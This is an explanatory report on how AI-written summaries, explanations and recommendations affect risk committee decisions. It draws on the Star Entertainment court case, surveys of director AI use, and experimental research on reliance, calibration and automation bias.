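# AI Explanations and Summaries in Risk Committees: Better Decisions or Only a Feeling of Understanding

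## Risk committees, what they read and what is expected of them

A risk committee is a small group, usually of board members, that oversees the risks an organisation takes. Banks and insurers nearly always have one. In other companies, the audit committee or the whole board may do the same work. The committee sets limits or recommends them to the full board, such as how much a bank may lend to property developers or how long a payment system may be down. It decides whether a business unit may exceed a limit. It also decides how to respond to warnings, such as a run of late payments or a critical letter from a regulator, and may choose to wait another quarter.

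Most risk committee members are non-executive directors, who sit on the board but hold no job in management. The committee meets a few times a year. The chief risk officer usually attends, presents the papers and answers questions.

Before each meeting, members receive a set of papers called a board pack. Staff in the business units typically draft the reports, the risk department checks and merges them, and senior executives edit them. The company secretary, who runs the board's procedures, assembles the pack and puts it on a secure website. At each step, people shorten the material and choose how serious a problem should sound. Non-executive directors see little besides the finished pack. They do not read customer files or sit with the traders, and they have no routine way of noticing that a warning was lost along the way.

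### Where AI enters

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write summaries, explanations and recommendations. Their output now enters the committee's papers at four points. Suppose a bank is close to its limit on lending to developers, and one large developer has asked for a loan that would take it over that limit.

The pack on this request may open with an AI summary, which management may have produced or a member may have made by giving the papers to a chatbot. A statistical model has raised its estimate of the developer's risk of default, and an LLM has turned the model's output into a written explanation that rents are falling and an older loan comes due in spring. The pack may also hold a recommendation, an AI output that proposes a choice or a rating, such as "refuse" or "high risk". Some researchers call a recommendation without reasons a black-box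 recommendation. If an LLM writes reasons for it in ordinary prose, those reasons are a narrative explanation. The last item is the dashboard, a page of charts and red, amber and green indicators, with a few lines of AI commentary on what has moved and why.

A committee member has the papers behind an AI summary and could read them given time, but she can seldom inspect a model that predicts defaults. The explanation may therefore be all she ever learns about how the model reached its figure.

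Summaries are probably the most common of the four. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, said in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) that AI mostly summarises papers and tidies minutes for now. Some companies have gone further. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom work. Its executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before high-level meetings.

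### How many directors use it

Three surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of AI use by boards. Nolen (2026), in *Board AI use rises*, reported on directors of listed American companies. OnBoard (2026) surveyed a wider mix of people who work on or for boards, and Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) drew mainly on company secretaries and in-house lawyers.

| Survey | Who answered | Main figure | Who stands behind it |
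|---|---|---|---|
| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025 | Diligent's research institute, with Corporate Board Member; Diligent sells board software |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, including directors, chief executives, secretaries and administrators | 92% of the directors had used AI for board work in the past six months | OnBoard, which sells board software |
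| Deloitte | Governance staff at 92 public and 14 private companies | 71% of public-company respondents did not know whether their board had used AI in meeting-related work | Deloitte, a professional-services firm, with the Society for Corporate Governance |

Much of the gap between the top two rows and the bottom one arises because directors told Diligent and OnBoard about their own habits, while Deloitte's respondents described other people's. A company secretary cannot see what a director pastes into a chatbot at home. Deloitte's 71% therefore means that many of the people who manage the board's papers do not know how directors read them, rather than that few directors use AI.

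The two software companies' figures also differ from each other. OnBoard's respondents came from several countries and included members of nonprofit boards, and its list of uses covered minutes and agendas. Diligent surveyed only directors of listed American companies. The gap is wider for summarising documents, the use that matters most here. Among OnBoard's AI-using directors, 54% summarised board papers or other documents with it, or about half of all its directors, against roughly 30% in the Diligent survey. Both companies sell approved tools as the remedy for the unapproved use they report, and people who answer a software firm's questionnaire may be keener on software than the average director. In Australia, directors' use of AI remains limited, partly because many lack access to secure systems, according to interviews reported in *AI and board reporting* by the Australian Institute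 of Company Directors (AICD).

Only Nolen reported results for risk committee members separately. They were more likely than other directors to use AI to draft or refine questions for management (37% against 20%) and to learn about unfamiliar technical topics (68% against 44%). The published percentages are consistent with 19 risk committee members and 85 other directors, so a few people's answers could have changed these figures substantially. None of the three surveys gives a figure for AI-written explanations of models or commentary on dashboards, which management would add before sending out the pack.

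### The Star casino case

The Federal Court of Australia has examined in unusual detail how a pack of papers can leave its readers poorly informed. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196, the corporate regulator, ASIC, sued directors and executives of Star Entertainment Group, a listed casino operator, alleging that they had not handled the risks of money laundering and crime with the care the law requires. One part of the case concerned junkets, which are businesses that bring in high-spending gamblers, and above all a junket called Suncity. The other part, according to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, concerned Star's dealings with its bank over China UnionPay cards, which customers were using to pay for gambling.

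Star's board packs ran to hundreds of pages, and at least once important papers arrived only moments before the day's meetings. In *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, Furness, Jones and colleagues (2026) recount that the packs contained some of the relevant risk information, but it was in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. Justice Michael Lee wrote that the pack had once been "a modest bundle of papers" and had become "an electronic publishing project". By his account, as reported by AICD, staff include everything because a full pack protects them from blame later. Directors then read what looks central, scan what seems material, and assume that somebody would have highlighted anything truly alarming.

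On 5 March 2026 Justice Lee found that Star Entertainment's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care and diligence. Bekier had critical information about serious risks but neither acted on it nor told the board. Martin was the officer responsible for raising legal and compliance risks, and her silence was not excused because others also knew of them. The court later ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and barred him from managing companies for six years. It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and barred her for seven years. Both filed appeals on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*.

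ASIC's case against the seven non-executive directors failed. They had argued that management kept information from them and that key details lay deep in the packs. The law let them rely on executives to report material risks unless they knew, or should have known, something that made this unsafe, and ASIC could not prove that they did. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that ASIC's two lines of argument also conflicted, because proving that executives had withheld information made it harder to blame the directors who never received it. The non-executives chose not to testify, so the court had to rely on minutes, emails and other documents of the time.

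In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) stressed that dismissing that part of the case did not endorse the board's governance. He was struck by how rarely the directors had pursued obvious lines of inquiry.

Near the end of the March judgment, Justice Lee saw nothing objectionable in directors getting help from AI. Technology could assist comprehension, he wrote, but "it cannot displace judgment". He objected to "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on "computer-generated distillations" that no agreed policy governs (reproduced in Shadow AI Watch, 2026). He wanted managers to be open about using AI to write the board pack, and directors to be open about using AI to digest it.

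These remarks were *obiter dicta*, comments by a judge that do not decide the case or bind later courts. The findings did not depend on whether any director had used AI. The remarks still carry weight because Australian judges had not discussed AI in the boardroom before, as Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of AI in corporate governance*. But no court in the Star litigation has ruled on a director who relied on an AI summary that turned out to be wrong.

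### A director's own judgement

The volume of board papers has been a poor excuse for missing errors in them since at least 2011. In *ASIC v Healey*, Justice John Middleton found that the directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that presented large short-term debts as long-term ones. He expected each director to take an intelligent interest in the information available, understand it and apply an enquiring mind, though he did not require "infinite knowledge or ability". He also held that a board can control the information it receives. If the pack is too long, directors can demand a shorter version or more time to read it.

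The Centro directors lost their case and the Star non-executives won theirs, and the difference matters for AI summaries. Centro's directors had to understand the accounts personally because approving them was the board's own act. The Star case concerned what executives should have reported to the board. A risk committee does both kinds of work in the same meeting. It approves a limit, which is its own decision, and it watches for problems that only management can report.

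Australian law gives directors some protection when they rely on others, as Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, explains in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. The Corporations Act presumes that reliance is reasonable if the information came from a suitable employee, a professional adviser, another director or a committee on which the director did not serve. The director must also have acted in good faith and independently assessed the information. Bell doubts that this presumption reliably covers the output of an AI system, because the system is not a person and a director will struggle to assess advice independently when nobody can trace the reasoning behind it. He also thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation could use the separate defence for honest business judgements.

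Other directors may rely on the risk committee's reading of the papers, so a mistake that its members pick up from a summary can reach people who never saw the summary.

Similarly, the American law firm Goodwin (2026) says that AI can help directors meet their duties to inform themselves and oversee the company, but does not fulfil either duty for them. However, some scholars whom Bell discusses expect that courts will eventually ask why a board did *not* use AI, given how much more it could have learned. Bell finds the most demanding versions of this argument too prescriptive. He argues that a board must ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide, but need not consult everything that exists.

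### Two answers

People who favour AI in the boardroom argue that directors have too much to read. The average board pack now runs to 220 pages, 27% more than in 2019, according to Board Intelligence, another seller of board software. Nobody reads that much with even attention, and busy people triage as the Star directors did. An LLM can process page 190 as readily as page 2. It can find the warning in the appendix, compare it with last quarter's paper and suggest what to ask, and directors can spend the hours saved on discussion. McEnteggart told Birchall that a director she has known for years has begun asking questions they would never have asked before. On this view, AI gives directors better material on which to base their judgement, and Justice Lee himself allowed that open, principled use of new technology could ease the overload.

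Sceptics reply that a lack of information was seldom the real problem. Justice Lee observed in the penalty judgment, as the law firm Clayton Utz reports, that governance failures seldom arise because information is entirely absent, and more often arise because people do not ask obvious questions. A polished summary may make this worse, because members who have read it feel that they have finished the work. A summary can also omit or misstate things, and it cannot restore what management left out of the pack. If a chief executive's report understates a danger, an accurate summary of the report will understate it too. Members who all read the same summary may also miss the same things, and Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, warned Birchall of a new source of groupthink. Managers who know that AI will read the pack also have less reason to keep it short.

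The surveys give the sceptics weak support. When OnBoard asked where AI had improved board effectiveness, 50% of respondents named efficiency in preparing materials and only 7% named stronger risk identification and oversight. These are opinions about benefits, and a board could be catching more risks without crediting the software, or fewer without knowing it. Asking directors cannot settle the matter, because both camps would expect them to say the material is useful. The camps disagree about whether the summary would help a committee spot the trouble with the developer's loan in the appendix. If AI relieves overload, a committee with the summary should spot it more often than one with the raw pack. If AI replaces judgement, the committee with the summary will miss it at least as often, and its members will believe they understood the papers.

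## Decision quality and how reliance on AI changes it

Suppose the committee reads the AI material on the developer's loan and refuses the request. Whether the material helped depends on whether refusing was a good decision. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's confidence.

What could be known includes facts the members did not know but could have found. If a warning about the developer was on page 190 of the pack, a committee that missed it made a worse decision than one that found it, even if its members reasoned faultlessly from the summary. The same applies to anything the members could have learned by asking the chief risk officer a plain question. Facts that management hid, and that no reasonable question would have uncovered, do not count against the committee.

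Researchers usually define decision quality more narrowly. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any measure built from the numbers of right and wrong decisions, and excludes efficiency. Reaching a refusal in ten minutes instead of forty saves time but doesn't make the refusal sounder, so the efficiency that half of OnBoard's respondents credited to AI is a separate benefit. Satisfaction and confidence are also separate from decision quality, since members can be pleased with a bad decision and sure it was right.

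Agreement with the AI is a more tempting measure because software can log it automatically. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 84 crowdworkers to predict whether American defendants would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI models. Final answers matched the AI advice 80% of the time with one model and 85% with five, but accuracy did not differ significantly with the number of models.

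### Two hard cases

Suppose that someone who read the papers properly would put the developer's chance of default at one in four. The bank would earn £2 million if the developer repays and lose £20 million if it defaults. Approving such a loan would lose the bank £3.5 million on average.

One committee approves the loan without looking at the rent figures, and the developer repays in full. The bank makes £2 million, but the approval was still reckless. It would have looked fine three times out of four, so a run of good results can hide a bad habit for years.

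Another committee works through the same papers and refuses the loan. A rival bank makes it and collects the £2 million, and shareholders complain that their own bank was too cautious. The refusal was sound when it was made, and the rival's profit does not change that. But suppose an appendix listed signed leases that made default very unlikely, and nobody read it. Then the refusal was a poor decision from the start, because the committee could have known about the leases.

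If committees answer only for what they could have known, they can blame every loss on bad luck. For a single loan, this excuse is hard to rebut without going back to the papers. It is less plausible over many loans, because if a bank gives each of a hundred borrowers a one-in-four chance of default and half of them default, its estimates were probably too low. Even then, a single property slump can make fifty borrowers default together, so the results of a hundred loans are weaker evidence than a hundred independent results would be.

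### The standards that studies use

Many experiments use tasks with known answers so that researchers can score people's decisions. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used hotel reviews from a collection in which half were fakes written by crowdworkers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Such tasks make scoring indisputable, but a question like whether to exceed a property limit has no known answer. Researchers also choose which cases participants see. The classifier in the hotel-review study was 86% accurate, but participants saw a selection on which it was right half the time. This is a good way to observe how people respond to errors, but it is a poor guide to how they behave when errors are rare.

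A panel of experienced risk officers could read the same pack and judge the decision, which comes closer to committee work. But experts disagree with one another, and they also share the habits of their profession. A panel of bankers in 2006 might well have approved mortgage lending that failed two years later. If the experts know how the loan turned out, hindsight will bias their marks, and if they have read the AI's recommendation, their marks will partly measure agreement with it.

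Decisions can be judged by later outcomes instead of by experts. Tsuchiya and Baba, for example, checked predictions against records of whether each defendant reoffended within two years. But outcomes depend on luck as well as judgement, as the two loan cases show, and they are known late. Some are never known, such as whether a borrower the bank refused would have repaid. A committee's own actions can also change the outcome. If it approves the loan and then monitors the developer closely, it may prevent the default it was right to worry about.

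### From following the AI to being right

Suppose people choose between two options, such as approve or refuse, and a standard determines which is right. The AI recommends the right option with probability *p*. People follow it at rate *r* when it is right and at rate *w* when it is wrong.

When the AI is right, people are right only if they follow it, which happens in a share *p* × *r* of all cases. When it is wrong, they are right only if they reject it, because rejecting one of two options means taking the other. That adds a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*). So:

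Accuracy = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

Agreement = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*w*

The two lines differ only in their last term. Following a wrong recommendation raises agreement and lowers accuracy.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. The AI is right 80% of the time. Following a wrong recommendation causes a loss of 10 units, and rejecting a right one causes a loss of 1.

| | *r* | *w* | Accuracy | Agreement | Expected loss per case |
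|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| With an explanation | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.72 |
| Follow every recommendation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Reject every recommendation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Without the explanation, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72. With it, people follow right recommendations slightly more often and wrong ones much more often, and accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72. Agreement rises from 0.76 to 0.84. A manager who tracked only agreement would report that the explanation had worked, and one who tracked only accuracy would report no effect. But losses rise, because following more right recommendations reduces the loss by 0.04 per case, while following more wrong ones increases it by 0.40.

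More generally, a change in the material changes accuracy by *p* times the rise in *r*, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in *w*. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a one-point rise in *r* offsets a four-point rise in *w*, so accuracy is not very sensitive to over-reliance. Expected loss is more sensitive to it. At a cost ratio of ten to one, the explanation's five-point rise in *r* would offset only a two-point rise in *w*.

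The bottom two rows show that following every recommendation gives the best accuracy but the worst loss, while rejecting every one is usually wrong but costs least. This is because the example uses costs suited to recommendations to approve, where a bad loan costs far more than a lost customer. At those stakes, an AI that is right four times in five is not reliable enough to justify approval, and neither group in the example distinguishes good recommendations from bad well enough to compensate. When the AI recommends refusal, the costs are reversed and overruling it becomes the riskier choice. A bank that measures *w* should therefore measure it separately for "approve" and "refuse" recommendations.

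Schoeffer and colleagues do the same accounting with shares of all cases, and show that people can reach the same accuracy while behaving very differently. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people can reach a final accuracy of 70% while following anything from 40% to 100% of its recommendations. Even people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones become more accurate by following more of them, provided the AI is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy simply by leading people to follow the AI more often.

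In their reanalysis of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, people were in roughly that position. The AI was right in about 67% of cases, and participants who saw a static explanation followed it in 86%. The published shares imply that they followed right recommendations 85% of the time and wrong ones 87% of the time. Their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected, so their accuracy was about six percentage points below that of the AI alone.

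Luck can produce the opposite impression. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten cases in which an AI is right on seven and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random. They calculate an 18% chance that the person makes more correct decisions than the AI. A risk committee takes few comparable decisions in a year, so a few successful overrides are very weak evidence of its skill.

When there are more than two options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so the term 1 − *w* in the formula becomes the rate at which people find the right answer when the AI is wrong. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the AI was right on 60% of the LSAT questions. Students who saw its LLM-written explanations chose its answer 89.2% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 ×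 0.475, or 72.5%, which matches the reported accuracy.

### Appropriate reliance

A value of 0.60 for *w* can describe two different situations. In one, 60% of people would have made the same mistake without the AI. In the other, everyone was right at first and 60% switched to the AI's wrong answer. Only the second is over-reliance, which means following wrong output when one could have done better without it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know what people thought before they saw the recommendation.

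Schemmer and colleagues therefore had participants answer, see the AI's verdict, and answer again. They set aside the cases in which the first answer already matched the AI, since nobody can tell there whether a person relied on it. From the remaining cases they calculated two rates:

- Correct switching, which they call relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which people adopted the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
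- Correct staying, or relative self-reliance, is the share in which people kept their answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

A person who scored 100% on both measures would take all the good advice and none of the bad. Schemmer's participants, who judged hotel reviews with AI advice but no explanation, scored 30% on correct switching and 72% on correct staying. Their main problem was under-reliance. They did not take most of the advice that would have corrected them, and wrong advice misled them in a little over a quarter of the cases where they had started out right.

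*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an image-classification experiment with 126 people. Explanations shown with confidence scores made participants more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to switch from a wrong answer when the AI was right. Measuring only over-reliance would have captured the improvement and missed the decline.

Committees also make estimates, for which switching is too crude a measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an alternative called weight of advice, the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. If a member thinks the developer has a 10% chance of default, reads an AI estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, she has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. Like a switching rate, this measures how far she followed the AI but not whether she should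 have.

These measures are hard to apply in a boardroom because committee members seldom write down a view before they read the pack, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions also lack a first answer, and that asking for one can alter the behaviour under study because people may cling to it. Even if members did record first answers, a committee would have several, with a discussion between them and the decision. Few studies have tested people like committee members. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. They also found that researchers have not agreed on common measures, and they warn against using trust as a substitute. Trust is an attitude, and a director who distrusts a model may still follow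 it when time is short.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated member says she is 80% sure of each of fifty judgements, about forty should turn out right. Good judgement takes more than calibration, since someone who gives every borrower the bank's average default rate will be well calibrated but unable to tell a sound developer from a failing one. But a committee still needs its members to be calibrated, because their confidence determines whether they ask another question or move to the next item.

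AI answers and explanations can affect confidence and accuracy differently. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence, rated from one to five, barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation. The study was small, and a five-point scale does not convert into percentages, so the results show that the explanation pushed students toward overconfidence, but not that they became overconfident.

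Poor calibration can also lead people to ignore good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 participants, people who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI. Experienced directors could plausibly make the same mistake.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The best-known meta-analysis of human-AI combinations is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The researchers gathered 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI that did not generate text. The researchers expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring can be pooled.

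People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a committee does when it approves or refuses. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though that difference could be due to chance.

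The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI did, the combination fell well short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. If so, a risk committee may judge well when to overrule AI on whether a loan suits the bank's strategy, but judge poorly when to overrule a statistical estimate of default.

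Comparing people who use AI with the better of people or AI working alone is a severe test for a committee, which cannot legally hand its decision to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the comparison with people alone suits high-stakes work, where people may be useful because they prevent rare but very serious errors. In the illustrative table, people who saw only the AI's recommendation were less accurate than the AI but still lost less than someone who followed it every time. Most of the pooled experiments counted all errors equally, so they could not have detected such a benefit. The gain over unaided people may also be somewhat inflated, because the results showed signs that studies finding a gain were more likely to be published.

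In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up to its 2024 review that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks. The analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The shortfall therefore also appears with generative AI. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, an arrangement that only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried.

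The two reviews disagree about explanations. In the 2024 review, experiments with explanations showed no significant advantage over those without. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI in experiments that included explanations (*p* = 0.002). This newer finding compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the strength of the AI. The team tested many such features without correcting for their number and calls the analysis exploratory. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and it could come entirely from a higher *r*. People could then also be following more wrong recommendations, which is expensive for a committee close to its lending limit.

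## Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It is one reason people follow wrong recommendations, and it leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on a wrong cue from the system. For example, a member votes to approve a developer's loan because the AI recommends it, although the rent figures on the next page suggest rejecting it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the dashboard shows property lending in green, for example, the committee may not ask about it and may miss the late payments listed in an appendix. Omission errors are harder to trace because the file contains no bad recommendation.

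Automation bias is a way of deciding in which a person accepts the AI's recommendation without checking it. A committee member who never checks is biased even in the quarters when the AI is right. Over-reliance is the result when a person follows a wrong recommendation but would have decided correctly without it. This can happen even to a member who examines the recommendation carefully, if she finds its reasons convincing.

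### Trust, anchoring and laziness

Suppose a bank has tested its loan-default model on several hundred past loans, and committee members accept the model's estimate for a small, ordinary loan without reworking it. Their trust is reasonable, and if the estimate turns out to be wrong, they were unlucky. They would be biased if they gave as little thought to a loan that breaches the limit, or to a type of borrower that was missing from the test.

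Anchoring occurs when a number a person has seen, whether from an AI or a colleague, pulls their own estimate toward it. It can affect even someone who reviews all the evidence. For example, a committee member who sees an AI estimate of a 10% chance of default might read every page and settle on 15%, when she would have settled on 25% without the AI's figure.

Automation bias can affect a diligent committee member who would have read the loan papers herself but sees the AI's recommendation and spends the hour on the cyber-security report instead. In a meeting, she looks the same as a lazy member who would not have read the papers before AI arrived either, because neither asks about the loan. To tell automation bias from laziness, a researcher has to compare similar people with and without the recommendation.

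### Pilots and accountability

The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and counted both kinds of error. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back through the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

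Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of participants and reported benefits among those who saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Directors already answer to regulators and courts, but usually years later and only when something has gone badly wrong, and during the meeting they are more likely to feel accountable for finishing the agenda.

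Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### Why people stop checking

Checking an AI's answer takes effort and helps only when the AI is wrong. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) models this trade-off. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1, and checking guarantees a right decision but takes effort equivalent to losing *C*, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of error exceeds *C*. If *C* is 0.2 and the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the person checks every case and is always right. If a better AI is wrong only 15% of the time, the person stops checking and makes worse decisions than before, because only 85% of them are right.

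The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, which is not always true for risk committees. It also suggests that people will check less when checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users do defer more to AI output that is hard to verify. A risk committee would then defer more to an estimate of default than to a summary, which is easier to verify.

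If the AI flags three of the twenty items on a committee's agenda, members will sensibly spend most of the meeting on those three and give less attention to the rest. This works unless a serious problem is among the other seventeen. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency about automation arises when other tasks compete for attention, as they do on any full agenda.

Responsibility also starts to feel shared. The modelling team built the system, the chief risk officer sent its output to the committee, and five other members have read it, so each person can assume that somebody else has checked it. Adding a second person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. In another experiment from 2000, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

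Committee members see too few AI errors to learn from. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a committee sees twenty recommendations a year, there is a 36% chance that a year passes without an error. When an error occurs, the committee may learn of it only years later, or never. Members who have stopped checking will not find the error themselves, so the AI's record looks better to them than it is.

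### Does better AI make people less attentive?

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, most of them American freelancers. Each judged 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could score every decision against a test result. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate theirs were. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

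The figures below add each group's estimated effect to the average of the recruiters without AI.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 |

The evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions is thin. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). They did better on a second measure, which also accounted for how confident they were in each decision, but that result was borderline (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06).

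The difference in time is much clearer, though it does not quite fit the image of falling asleep. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer, perhaps because they knew it was weaker. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* wrongly reports that they made worse decisions, in a passage that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

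The largest loss in the table came instead from people overruling the AI when it was right. The AI was right 85% of the time, but the people it helped were right only 74% of the time, so they would have gained about ten points by accepting every recommendation. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong followed it only about 85% of the time. They were attentive enough to overrule it, but often did so when it was right.

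Unlike a risk committee, these recruiters also knew the AI's error rate and had practised with it on cases with known answers. A committee reading LLM commentary usually does not know the commentary's error rate, so it cannot tell whether to be wary of it.

### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own without evaluating it. In three experiments, they gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

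In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than the people who worked alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether incentives and feedback help. One group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. For comparison, everyone answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

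| Share of right answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Incentives and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overrode the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20% to 42%. People also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still did 19 points worse than without one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Risk committees also rarely get feedback on their decisions within seconds.

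In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they answered 33% of puzzles correctly, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. Regular chatbot users under time pressure scored 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Time pressure did not significantly change how selective people were in following its advice. But in Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it and found the right answer only 6% of the time, roughly a third of the usual rate. Some of this drop came from people running out of time, which the researchers scored as a wrong answer.

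"Surrender" is too strong a word for what the experiments measured. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. But the wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, so many participants would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have thought about the chatbot's explanation and been persuaded. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% in the first experiment is a better measure of the harm. In that experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still scored about 51% overall, slightly more than those without one. People failed most of the puzzles on their own, so the chatbot's right answers raised the overall score by more than its wrong answers lowered it.

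### Training and experience

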